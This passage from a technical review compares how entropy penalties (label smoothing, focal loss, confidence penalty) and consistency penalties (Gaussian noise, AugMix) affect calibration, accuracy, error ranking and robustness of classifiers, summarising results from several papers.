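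| | Label smoothing | 63.73 | 2.27 | 1.37 |
| | Focal loss | 60.36 | 2.34 | 2.14 |
| 20 Newsgroups | Cross-entropy | 72.85 | 20.82 | 3.11 |
| | Label smoothing | 72.81 | 5.85 | 5.22 |
| | Focal loss | 59.17 | 3.82 | 3.77 |

Temperature scaling removes the calibration advantage of label smoothing and focal loss over ordinary cross-entropy. On CIFAR-100 without scaling, label smoothing cut ECE from 19.53% to 2.27% and focal loss cut it to 2.34%, while accuracy fell from 64.64% to 63.73% and 60.36%, respectively. After scaling, cross-entropy had an ECE of 1.35%, against 1.37% for label smoothing and 2.14% for focal loss, and it kept its higher accuracy. Cross-entropy had the lowest ECE of the three after scaling on every dataset. The logit penalty beat it only on 20 Newsgroups, with an ECE of 2.71%.

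The difference between 1.35% and 1.37% is meaningless, because the runs varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points and even a perfectly calibrated network would have an average ECE of about 1% with 15 bins and 10,000 test images. The gap on CIFAR-10, 0.95% against 2.54%, is much too large to be this kind of noise.

Wang and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its ECE on the test data. This makes the penalties look better in the comparison without temperature scaling, yet cross-entropy still caught up when scaled with a temperature fitted on separate validation data. Choosing by ECE alone may also exaggerate the loss of accuracy, since a weaker penalty might have improved ECE less but kept more answers correct. The strength with the lowest ECE fell as they trained on larger parts of CIFAR-10, so a setting that works on one dataset may be too strong for another.

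### When accuracy rises, holds or falls

The largest drops in accuracy come from focal loss with a high $\gamma$. In the table, accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 with $\gamma = 3$, and by 4.3 points on CIFAR-100 and 13.7 points on 20 Newsgroups with $\gamma = 5$. Drops this large are not typical of focal loss, and stalled training at high $\gamma$ could explain them. In *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement*, Singh, Bay and colleagues (2021) found smaller drops of 0.6 points for a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 and 1.4 points for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

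Label smoothing can raise or lower accuracy. In experiments by Singh and colleagues, it raised the accuracy of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, from 93.74% to 94.11% on CIFAR-10, a gain well above the variation between runs. It lowered the DenseNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 79.57% to 78.74%. It made no difference on 20 Newsgroups, and its 0.2-point gain on SVHN is within the variation between runs. The 0.9-point loss on CIFAR-100 in the table is only slightly larger than that variation.

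With the confidence penalty, accuracy stayed within about half a point of ordinary training on all the datasets Singh and colleagues used. In several cases, the penalty improved calibration less than focal loss did. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, it reduced ECE from 4.80% to 4.32%, while focal loss reduced it to 3.48%. Singh and colleagues suspect that their penalty was too weak, so these results are little evidence of how much a stronger one would reduce accuracy.

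### Calibrated and easy to recalibrate

Wang and colleagues distinguish calibrated networks from *calibratable* ones, whose probabilities may be far off but can be fixed by a simple correction after training. On CIFAR-10, the correction reduced the ordinary network's ECE from 6.43% to 0.95%. For the label-smoothed network, the best temperature was 0.96, which hardly changes the probabilities, and ECE only fell from 2.72% to 2.54%.

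They conclude that the penalties bring average confidence into line with average accuracy without making the confidence in individual predictions accurate. Suppose a network is right on 95% of its easy inputs and 65% of its hard ones, with equally many of each, and its confidence is 0.85 on the easy inputs and 0.75 on the hard ones. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 0.80, but the confidence is off by 0.10 on every input. A single temperature moves both confidences up or both down, so it cannot correct both. The CIFAR-10 results show part of this pattern. After temperature scaling, the networks trained with penalties were still overconfident on their less certain predictions.

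A more flexible correction would fix the confidences in the example, provided the two groups still have different ones. *Histogram binning* replaces each confidence with the accuracy of validation predictions that had similar confidence. It reduced the label-smoothed network's ECE on CIFAR-10 to 0.94%, close to the ordinary network's 0.74%. Much of the trouble with temperature scaling therefore came from the pattern of the errors, which a better remapping could correct.

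Wang and colleagues argue that the penalties also erase information about which examples are hard. For each training example, they recorded the epoch (pass through the training data) after which the network always classified it correctly, which tends to be later for harder examples. In networks trained with cross-entropy, the largest logits covered a wide range, and those for examples learned early were partly separated from those for examples learned late. Label smoothing compressed both groups into a narrow range where they overlapped. The narrow range alone would be harmless because a low temperature can widen it, but no temperature can separate examples with the same logits.

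The squeezing seems to happen as training goes on. At every epoch, they searched for the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on the test set. With label smoothing on SVHN and CIFAR-10, this lowest ECE began to rise after about ten epochs, and it rose earlier and further with stronger smoothing. They attribute the rise to the network starting to fit the hard examples at this stage, while the penalty holds down its confidence on the easy ones.

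If holding down confidence is harmful, encouraging it might help. To test this, Wang and colleagues reversed focal loss:

$$L_{\text{inverse}} = -(1+p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

This gives extra weight to examples that the network already fits. As expected, it usually made calibration worse before temperature scaling, but after scaling it gave a lower ECE than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Plain cross-entropy did well on SVHN, and a mild focal loss with $\gamma = 1$ was best on 20 Newsgroups, so neither adding nor removing weight from well-fitted examples is better on every dataset.

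### How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones

The clinic example showed that ECE is poor at detecting lost information. Singh and colleagues measured refinement more directly with the *area under the ROC curve* (AUROC), the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 50% if confidence is useless for finding errors and 100% if every correct prediction ranks above every wrong one. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so a remapping that keeps this order cannot improve it.

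| Network and data | Cross-entropy | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty | Focal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 90.90 | 75.96 | 88.28 | 84.50 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 93.80 | 73.46 | 93.64 | 92.40 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-100 | 87.07 | 81.36 | 86.78 | 86.59 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 86.78 | 85.14 | 86.41 | 85.17 |

Label smoothing did the most damage in these comparisons. With VGG-16, AUROC dropped by 15 points even though the usual measures all improved. Accuracy rose, ECE fell from 4.80% to 3.86%, and the Brier score, multiplied by 100, fell from 10.92 to 10.47. A single proper score can improve despite a loss of this kind, because better accuracy and calibration can outweigh it.

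The damage was much smaller on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues suspect that overfitting explains the difference, since their ordinary networks classified over 99% of the CIFAR training images correctly but only 78% of the ImageNet ones. They did not test this by varying the amount of overfitting on one dataset.

They also offer a theoretical argument. If a network is overconfident in every bin, the absolute values in the formula for ECE drop out, leaving

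$$\mathrm{ECE} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}.$$

Lowering every confidence slightly then reduces ECE, regardless of which predictions are right. This supports the view that penalties mostly correct average confidence. The next step, which turns the equation into a link between ECE and AUROC, is less convincing because it replaces the network's accuracy with a different quantity, the accuracy of separating right predictions from wrong ones, averaged over possible thresholds.

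### Why label smoothing makes errors harder to reject

In *selective classification*, a network makes a prediction only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Its *coverage* is the share of inputs for which it makes a prediction, and its *risk* is the error rate on those predictions. In *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50 and a small Vision Transformer on ImageNet, changing only the amount of label smoothing. Smoothing slightly reduced the error rate at full coverage. But when risk was limited to 1%, the smoothed networks had a coverage close to zero, because they made too many errors even in their most confident predictions.

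Ideal predictions would rank inputs by confidence in the same order with or without label smoothing. Label smoothing must therefore damage the ranking where the network fits some inputs worse than others, and Xia and colleagues trace this damage to the gradients.

For NLL, the gradient of the expected loss with respect to logit $z_k$ is $p_k - \eta_k$, where $\eta_k$ is again the true probability of class $k$. With label smoothing, it is $p_k - (1-\varepsilon)\eta_k - \varepsilon/K$. Subtracting the first from the second gives the effect of the smoothing:

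$$\varepsilon\left(\eta_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so a positive value means an extra downward push. For the class that the network predicts, $\eta_k$ is the probability that the prediction is right, or $1 - P_{\text{error}}$. The extra push on the top logit is therefore

$$\varepsilon\left(1 - P_{\text{error}} - \frac{1}{K}\right).$$

The more likely the prediction is to be right, the harder smoothing pushes its top logit down.

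Suppose a network with 1,000 classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ is equally confident about two images, but its prediction has a 95% chance of being right for the first and a 40% chance for the second. Smoothing adds a downward push of about 0.095 to the first image's top logit and 0.040 to the second's, so the prediction that is more likely to be wrong tends to end up with the higher confidence. The same thing happens with individual labels. If the prediction matches the label, the downward push is almost 0.1, and if it does not, smoothing raises the top logit very slightly.

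This argument concerns training examples, so it does not prove that the ranking will also get worse on new ones. But measurements on new images support the argument. Among the smoothed ResNet's predictions with equal confidence, the wrong ones had larger top logits than the right ones. With ordinary training, the top logits were about the same in both groups.

The confidence penalty does not have this imbalance. Its gradient depends only on the predicted probabilities, so two images with the same prediction get the same gradient, whatever their labels. This may be why the penalty had so little effect on AUROC in the table, although its low strength there could also be the reason.

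Unfamiliar images make the problem worse. Xia and colleagues combined 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same classes and counted errors in the most confident 10% of predictions. The ordinary ResNet made 168 errors in 9,088 predictions, compared with 470 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 905 at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. Most of the increase came from the sketches. The error rate for sketches in the most confident 10% rose from 6.4% to 17.8% and then 27.4%. The Vision Transformer showed the same trend, but less strongly.

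The researchers also found worse selective classification in street-scene segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, and in smaller tests on film reviews and tables of customer data. Label smoothing is standard in many recipes for training image models, including ConvNeXt's. Its wide use could help explain why some very accurate ImageNet models are poor at flagging their own errors.

*Logit normalisation*, which Cattelan and Silva introduced in 2024, repairs much of the damage without retraining. It subtracts the average logit from each logit and then ranks predictions by

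$$s = \frac{\max_k z_k}{\bigl(\sum_k |z_k|^p\bigr)^{1/p}}$$

instead of by softmax confidence. Here $p$ is a whole number from 1 to 8, chosen on validation data. The score uses the size of the logits, which softmax ignores. Suppose the two leading logits are 4 and 2 for one prediction and 8 and 6 for another, and the other classes are negligible. Both have a softmax confidence of 0.88, but with $p = 2$ their scores are 0.89 and 0.80. In a label-smoothed network, large top logits at a given confidence are a sign of error, so the score moves the suspect predictions down the ranking.

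With this score, the smoothed networks came close to the ordinary ones at low coverage and kept their slightly lower overall error rate. The ordinary networks barely changed, which fits the explanation, since their top logits held no extra information. These results qualify the claim that penalties erase information about hard examples, because some of it remains in the logits until softmax discards their overall level. The score improves the ranking but is not a calibrated probability, and on one of the street scenes a large group of wrong pixels still ranked as confident.

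### Calibration when the data change

A network that is underconfident on ordinary data might be well calibrated on harder data. In Singh and colleagues' ImageNet results, label smoothing raised the ResNet's ECE from 3.37% to 5.86% on the ordinary test set but lowered it from 8.12% to 3.57% on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way. Accuracy was about 12 points lower on the new set, so the smoothed network's lower confidence was probably closer to its accuracy there.

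Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, studied this on a much larger scale. They trained 420 models on eight tasks, including mammograms, chest X-rays, tissue slides and wildlife photographs. The shifts were natural, such as a new scanner, hospital or location. They compared cross-entropy, label smoothing, the confidence penalty, focal loss, and the combination of label smoothing and the confidence penalty. They kept the strengths of label smoothing and the confidence penalty the same for all tasks, because a user cannot tune a penalty on a shift that has not happened.

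Without any correction after training, the two penalties together gave the best-calibrated probabilities under shift. For models trained from scratch, the combination had the lowest ECE on seven of the eight tasks and the lowest Brier score on six. On two tasks with everyday photographs, its ECE was half that of cross-entropy. Neither penalty alone was as reliable. Class-averaged accuracy was similar for all the losses.

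Once Roschewitz and colleagues corrected the probabilities after training, no loss was consistently better than cross-entropy, and they conclude that training penalties are unnecessary in that case. The most effective corrections for single models under dataset shift used validation data with added photographs of textures unrelated to the task. The researchers added about one such photograph for every ten validation images and labelled each as equally likely to be any class. With these photographs included, even simple temperature scaling did as well as a method designed for such shift.

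Both approaches often made calibration worse on ordinary data. Suppose predictions with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time on ordinary data and 70% of the time after a shift. A single temperature that lowers their confidence to 0.7 corrects the shifted predictions but makes the ordinary ones underconfident. A penalty that lowers confidence on all inputs has the same problem. To be well calibrated on both kinds of data, the network would have to detect which inputs are unfamiliar.

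The choice of loss also mattered less than whether the model was pretrained. Models fine-tuned from large pretrained networks were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction was used. Roschewitz and colleagues measured calibration with ECE and the Brier score but did not test how well confidence separates errors from correct answers, so losses that look equal after correction could still differ in selective classification.

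### Losses designed to reduce the conflict

The penalties above raise entropy largely regardless of whether a prediction is right. *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks* (Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, 2021) proposed two more selective additions to the loss. One is a soft version of ECE that a network can train on. Ordinary ECE gives no useful gradient because a small change in confidence leaves a prediction in the same bin. The soft version assigns each prediction partly to every bin, and mostly to the nearest ones.

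The other addition sorts predictions by whether they are accurate (A) or inaccurate (I) and certain (C) or uncertain (U), and uses soft counts of each kind:

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{n_{AU} + n_{IC}}{n_{AC} + n_{IU}}\right)$$

The loss falls when right predictions become more certain and wrong ones less certain. It acts like an entropy penalty that reverses when the prediction is right. A network that has memorised its training set makes no training errors to learn from, so Karandikar and colleagues needed a modified training procedure for this case.

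On CIFAR-100, a Wide ResNet trained with focal loss and the second loss had an ECE of 1.57% and an accuracy of 78.1%, compared with 9.10% and 78.7% for cross-entropy without temperature scaling. The reported result is an 82% reduction in ECE for a 0.7% relative loss of accuracy. Against cross-entropy with temperature scaling, which had an ECE of 5.36%, the reduction is about 70%. These figures are not comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because this version of ECE squares the gaps before averaging them and so gives more weight to large ones.

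The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, the best soft loss had an ECE of 1.19% and an accuracy of 95.1%, against 1.95% and 95.5% for cross-entropy with temperature scaling. On ImageNet, the better soft loss had an ECE of 2.26% without scaling, against 2.17% for cross-entropy with scaling, which was also slightly more accurate. The reported drop in accuracy is small partly because Karandikar and colleagues' main comparison includes only runs within 1% of the most accurate one. In the wider set of experiments, adding the second loss to a squared-error loss on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy from 95.0% to 92.0%.

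*Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues, 2026) adds an "unknown" output class to represent the network's uncertainty. The loss penalises the network when it gives a wrong class more probability than "unknown". It also uses focal weighting, and it replaces the fixed label with a running average of the network's predictions for the true class, which steadies training.

On CIFAR-100 with VGG-16, the new loss had an ECE of 3.45% and an accuracy of 71.26%. Cross-entropy had an ECE of 13.17% and an accuracy of 72.06%, but temperature scaling brought these to 3.03% and 72.10%, both better than the new loss. With a 110-layer ResNet, the new loss and scaled cross-entropy were nearly equal. The new loss compared best on Food-101, a set of photographs of dishes, where its ECE was 0.81% against 2.26% for scaled cross-entropy, though its accuracy was 0.7 points lower. The new loss therefore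 improves calibration in some settings, but the evidence does not show that it removes the conflict between calibration and accuracy.

Networks trained with this loss were also hard to recalibrate. Temperature scaling raised the VGG-16 network's ECE from 3.45% to 9.41%. A likely cause is that the temperature is fitted to minimise NLL, which can raise ECE when a single temperature cannot fit the pattern of errors. Gómez-Gálvez and colleagues instead argue that temperature scaling was designed for overconfident networks, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because a temperature below 1 corrects underconfidence, as it did for ConvNeXt. Karandikar and colleagues found that temperature scaling also raised ECE with plain focal loss on CIFAR-100, from 4.66% to 6.47%. Correcting each class separately worked better for the new loss, lowering the VGG-16 network's ECE to 2.67%. Gómez-Gálvez and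 colleagues leave its performance in selective classification and under dataset shift to future work.

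## How consistency penalties work

A consistency penalty compares two predictions, while an entropy penalty depends on one at a time. A consistency penalty has no target for confidence or entropy, so it can only affect calibration indirectly.

### The general recipe

Take a training input $x$ with label $y$ and apply a random perturbation, such as added noise or a small rotation, to get a copy $\tilde{x}$. The loss is

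$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\, D\bigl(p(x), p(\tilde{x})\bigr),$$

where $D$ is a divergence, usually KL or Jensen–Shannon, and $\lambda$ sets the strength. Suppose a two-class network gives the true class 0.9 on the clean input and 0.7 on the noisy copy. The KL divergence is then 0.116. If the noisy copy gets 0.99 instead, the divergence is 0.144, so the penalty discourages rises in confidence as well as falls.

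Ordinary data augmentation also trains on perturbed copies, but it gives each copy the original one-hot label, which pushes the predicted probability of the true class toward 1. A consistency penalty instead pulls the prediction for the copy toward the prediction for the clean input, which might give the true class a probability of only 0.7 if the input is a blurry digit. Some methods combine the two. For example, *Robustness through Data Augmentation Loss Consistency* (Huang, Halbe and colleagues, 2021) averages the task loss over the clean input and its copy, then adds the penalty.

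The divergence is calculated without labels, so a network can also learn from unlabelled inputs. The idea comes from semi-supervised learning, where only a few examples have labels. *Robust Alignment* (2026) traces it to methods such as the Π-model, Temporal Ensembling and Mean Teacher. The Π-model compares the predictions from two randomly perturbed passes of the same input. Temporal Ensembling compares the current prediction with a running average of earlier ones, and Mean Teacher compares it with the prediction of a second network, whose weights are a running average of the first network's weights.

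This method assumes that the perturbation leaves the right answer unchanged. Huang and colleagues tested a case where the answer changes, using handwritten 6s and 9s. They added copies turned by 180 degrees and swapped the labels, since an upside-down 6 is a 9. On test digits turned by 45 degrees, a KL penalty between the two predictions never beat training without the rotated copies, and accuracy fell as $\lambda$ grew. Their alternative penalty, $\bigl(\sqrt{\ell(x,y)} - \sqrt{\ell(\tilde{x},\tilde{y})}\bigr)^2$, compares the two losses, each computed with its own label. It only requires the model to give the two right answers the same probability, and it beat ordinary training.

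Other consistency penalties compare an input with its neighbours in the data, with the most harmful perturbation an adversary can find, or with a rephrased prompt. The methods below all use random perturbations.

### Gaussian noise and the slope of the loss

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis (2021), in *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*, use the simplest perturbation. For each training image they draw a noise level $\sigma$ uniformly between 0 and $\sigma_{\max}$, then add independent Gaussian noise $\delta$ with that standard deviation to every pixel value. Varying the level keeps the network from adapting to one particular strength of noise. The penalty is the average KL divergence over one to three noisy copies:

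$$L = -\log p_y(x) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x) \parallel p(x+\delta)\bigr)$$

A Taylor expansion gives a simpler form for small noise. The divergence is zero at $\delta = 0$ and never negative, so it has no linear term there. The leading term is quadratic:

$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x) \parallel p(x+\delta)\bigr) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} G(x)\,\delta, \qquad G(x) = \sum_k p_k\,(\nabla_x \log p_k)(\nabla_x \log p_k)^{\top}$$

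The matrix $G$ is the *Fisher information* of the prediction with respect to the input. It measures how fast the predicted distribution changes as the input moves in each direction. Since the noise is independent across pixels, the average of $\delta\delta^{\top}$ is $\sigma^2$ times the identity matrix, and only the trace of $G$ remains:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p(x) \parallel p(x+\delta)\bigr) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,G(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_k p_k\,\lVert \nabla_x \log p_k \rVert^2$$

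Averaging over the random noise level replaces $\sigma^2/2$ with $\sigma_{\max}^2/6$.

If the label were $k$, the loss would be $-\log p_k$, and its squared slope with respect to the input would be $\lVert \nabla_x \log p_k \rVert^2$. The trace penalty averages these squared slopes over all possible labels, weighting each by its predicted probability. When the network is confidently right, nearly all the weight falls on the true label, so the penalty flattens the true loss around that input, but the true label's slope gets little weight when its predicted probability is low.

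Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis argue that the penalty also lowers the curvature of the loss, because $G$ equals the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Their proof omits the term $\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\nabla_x^2 z_k$, which comes from the curvature of the logits. The omission matters little for networks built from piecewise linear units, as many image classifiers are, because their logits have no curvature except at the joins between pieces. On CIFAR-10, training with the penalty gave a lower slope and a lower estimated curvature than ordinary training.

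However, the noise used in training is not very small. With $\sigma = 0.2$ on each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image, the noise vector has a length of about 11. The expansion therefore predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

### Two useless ways to make the penalty small

With two classes, let $p$ be the probability of the first class and $g = z_1 - z_2$ the logit gap. Then $\nabla \log p = (1-p)\nabla g$ and $\nabla \log(1-p) = -p\,\nabla g$, which gives

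$$\mathrm{tr}\,G = p(1-p)^2\lVert \nabla_x g \rVert^2 + (1-p)p^2\lVert \nabla_x g \rVert^2 = p(1-p)\,\lVert \nabla_x g \rVert^2.$$

This product is small if either factor is small. The gradient $\nabla_x g$ is zero when the network gives every input the same prediction. The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero when the prediction is *saturated*, meaning that $p$ is close to 0 or 1, whether or not the prediction is right. It is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.001 at $p = 0.999$. A network can therefore cut the penalty on an input 250-fold by moving $p$ from 0.5 to 0.999, without making its logit gap any less sensitive to noise.

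The penalty can push confidence in opposite directions on different inputs. Suppose training could only multiply all the logits by a common factor $s$. The penalty would then be proportional to $s^2 p(1-p)$, where $p$ also depends on $s$. The penalty is largest at a logit gap of about 2.4, or a confidence of 0.92. Below that point, the penalty lowers confidence by shrinking the logits, and above it, the penalty raises confidence by enlarging them.

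Consistency does not imply calibration. The clinic model, which treats all patients alike, has zero consistency penalty and zero ECE. If its confidence were 0.99 instead of 0.7, its consistency penalty would still be zero, but its ECE would be 0.29.

The task loss has to rule out these solutions. The two versions of the clinic model have average NLLs of 0.61 and 1.39, and a model that can recognise sick patients would easily score lower. NLL also heavily penalises saturated wrong answers, because it grows without limit as the true class's probability falls to zero. But it does not rule out near-certainty on training examples that the network classifies correctly, because both terms of the loss are then close to zero.

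The penalty may still reduce overconfidence indirectly. The logit gap has to pass through zero somewhere between inputs of two different classes, and a gentle slope limits how large it can become on either side. If the slope never exceeds 1 and an input lies 3 units from the boundary, the gap is at most 3 and the confidence at most 0.95. The penalty encourages such a limit but doesn't guarantee it, because it measures slopes only around training inputs and gives them little weight where predictions are saturated.

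Predictions can also be stable but wrong in practice. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes, including slight blur and JPEG compression, to test images for networks trained without a consistency penalty. On retinal scans, seven networks kept their predicted class under 91% to 94% of the changes but classified only 57% to 66% of the scans correctly. Their ECE ranged from 0.115 to 0.167. A two-degree rotation, one of the six changes, had no effect on these tiny images, and without it the networks kept their predicted class under about 90% to 92% of the changes. The mix of classes also differed between the training and test sets, and correcting for this closed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and a score based on stability.

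Kalita and Singh also tested how well this score, which combines the stability of the class and of the confidence, finds errors. Its average AUROC across 16 combinations of convolutional network and dataset was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for ordinary confidence. They argue that a perturbation changes the predicted class only if it moves the logits enough to close the gap between the top two, and this gap can already be measured from the clean prediction. Stability therefore mostly repeats information that confidence provides. The exceptions were inputs for which the confidence itself is misleading, such as CIFAR-10 images with added noise, where stability found errors better than the logit gap did. These experiments measured stability only in trained networks, so they do not show what a penalty does during training.

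### AugMix

*AugMix* (Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues, 2019) uses perturbations more varied than noise to help image classifiers cope with corruptions they have never seen, such as fog or motion blur. Variety matters because networks tend to memorise the particular distortions in their training data. But applying many perturbations in a row soon makes an image unrecognisable.

AugMix gets variety by blending several short chains of operations:

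1. Build three chains, each of one to three random operations such as rotating, shifting, shearing or reducing the number of colour levels.
2. Apply each chain to the original image and average the three results with random weights.
3. Blend this average with the original image, again with a random weight.

Training makes two such versions of each image and compares three predictions, $p_1$ for the original and $p_2$ and $p_3$ for the mixed versions. With $m$ as their average, the three-way Jensen–Shannon divergence is

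$$\mathrm{JS}(p_1, p_2, p_3) = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \parallel m) = H(m) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} H(p_i).$$

The loss is cross-entropy on the original image plus $\lambda$ times this divergence, with $\lambda = 12$. If the true class has probability 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 in the three predictions, the divergence is 0.11 and the penalty is 1.34, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.105. The divergence cannot exceed $\log 3$, which limits the effect of one badly distorted image. It is zero whenever the three predictions agree, so the same two useless solutions minimize it.

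Hendrycks and colleagues measured how much each part contributes on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, copies of the CIFAR test sets with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They did not train with blur, noise or other operations that overlap with these corruptions. The table gives the error rates of a Wide ResNet in percent.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.9 | 53.3 |
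| One random chain | 17.0 | 43.6 |
| One random chain and consistency term | 14.7 | 40.8 |
| Mixed chains | 13.1 | 39.8 |
| Mixed chains and consistency term | 11.2 | 35.9 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the mixed images alone reduced error from 26.9% to 13.1%, and the consistency term reduced it further to 11.2%. Most of the reduction came from the augmentation, although the term still removed about one in seven of the remaining errors. This comparison covers only error rates, so it does not show how each affected calibration.

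The full method reduced *root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error*, a variant of ECE based on squared gaps. Averaged over four networks, it fell from 5.7% to 3.6% on clean CIFAR-10 and from 23.0% to 8.5% on CIFAR-10-C. On ImageNet-C, the corrupted version of ImageNet, AugMix gave better-calibrated predictions than ordinary training as the corruptions grew more severe. With AugMix and ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks, calibration error stayed almost level while the error rate rose.

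Clean accuracy did not fall overall. The average error on clean CIFAR-10 fell from 5.4% to 5.1%, though one of the four networks had its error rise from 6.1% to 6.5%. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50's clean error fell from 23.9% to 22.4%. The network was trained with AugMix for 180 epochs, twice as long as usual, which could account for part of the gain.

*Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025) still uses the recipe's three views and weight of 12 on ImageNet, but its method learns the augmentation severity during training.

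### Clean accuracy, noisy accuracy and calibration

Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis compared their noise penalty with AugMix on a ResNet-18. They also trained a network on noisy images with cross-entropy alone. Noisy accuracy and noisy ECE are averages over non-Gaussian noise types, because training used Gaussian noise. All values are percentages, measured without temperature scaling. The ECE values for Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, come from a later version of *Diverse Gaussian Noise Consistency Regularization for Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration*.

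| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | Clean ECE | Noisy ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 94.3 | 60.3 | 3.3 | 29.3 |
| | AugMix | 94.9 | 85.0 | 1.0 | 4.8 |
| | Noise only | 91.6 | 89.9 | 4.2 | 5.0 |
| | Noise penalty | 93.6 | 90.9 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 75.8 | 30.6 | 7.0 | 31.5 |
| | AugMix | 76.4 | 57.0 | 2.1 | 15.7 |
| | Noise only | 67.8 | 65.5 | 10.3 | 10.8 |
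| | Noise penalty | 72.8 | 68.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 59.1 | 24.5 | 9.0 | 25.7 |
| | AugMix | 60.4 | 31.3 | 3.7 | 21.6 |
| | Noise only | 51.3 | 37.3 | 9.5 | 14.8 |
| | Noise penalty | 56.0 | 39.5 | 8.5 | 14.2 |

The noise penalty lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 3 points on the other two datasets. Training on noisy images without the penalty lowered it much more, by 8 points on CIFAR-100. The penalty seems to keep most of the benefit of noise with less than half the loss in accuracy. However, only the version with the penalty computes cross-entropy on clean images, so part of the recovered accuracy may come from training on clean images.

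On clean images, the noise penalty improved ECE only slightly, and much less than AugMix did. The large improvements were on noisy images, where accuracy also rose substantially. The form of the penalty would suggest this pattern, because it pulls the confidence on a noisy image toward the confidence on the clean one, which is appropriate only if accuracy stays similar too. If a network is right on 95% of clean images and 70% of noisy ones, keeping its confidence at 0.95 on both makes it overconfident by 0.25 on the noisy images. With the noise penalty, adding noise lowered accuracy by 2.7 points and raised ECE by 0.8 on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.5 points and 5.7 on Tiny-ImageNet.

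AugMix's calibration is steady on ImageNet-C, but not under every kind of corruption. Under noise on Tiny-ImageNet, its ECE rose from 3.7% to 21.6%, although this figure varied widely between runs.

The strength of the penalty matters for the cost. Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis chose $\lambda$ for high accuracy on noisy images, and weaker settings kept more clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with one noisy copy per image, the results were:

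| $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 74.4 | 62.2 |
| 0.05 | 74.4 | 65.4 |
| 0.1 | 74.2 | 67.1 |
| 0.2 | 73.3 | 67.7 |
| 0.3 | 73.0 | 67.9 |

Most of the gain in robustness comes at small values of $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 0.3 increases accuracy on noisy images by 0.8 points but lowers it on clean ones by 1.2. The clean accuracies are probably all slightly too high, because the researchers kept the version of each network that had the best clean accuracy on the test set.

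### Why noise costs more than milder augmentation

A network can be consistent only if it relies on features that the perturbation preserves. Suppose the outline of an animal is enough to identify it in 75% of photographs, and the texture of its fur raises this to 80%. If noise hides the texture, a perfectly consistent network has to give the same prediction with and without it, so it cannot use the texture in clean photographs either, and its accuracy on them falls to 75%. Rotating or shifting the photograph leaves the texture visible, so a network can be consistent under these changes and still use it.

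Gaussian noise obscures fine detail the most because it is equally strong at all spatial frequencies, from broad patches to pixel-sized specks, while natural images have much less signal at the high frequencies that carry fine detail. Ordinary networks depend on that detail. When Hendrycks and colleagues added wave patterns of different frequencies to CIFAR-10 images, an ordinary network remained fairly accurate with the broad patterns, but some of the fine ones raised its error rate above 80%.

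Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis's noise penalty seems to complement AugMix. A ResNet-18 trained with both correctly classified 67.8% of CIFAR-100 images, averaged over all kinds of corruption, compared with 64.8% for AugMix alone and 62.1% for the noise penalty alone. They believe that AugMix mainly protects against low-frequency changes and the noise penalty against high-frequency ones, although AugMix also made the network much more robust to medium and fine wave patterns.

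The loss of accuracy also depends on the size of the network, so lost detail does not fully explain it. In a ResNet-18 with layers five times as wide, the noise penalty left clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 75.3%, the same as ordinary training. Adding AugMix raised it to 77.6%. In a DenseNet-121, the noise penalty alone lowered clean accuracy from 74.2% to 71.6%. A wide network may have enough capacity to learn both features that work under noise and features that depend on fine detail, although nobody tested this directly.

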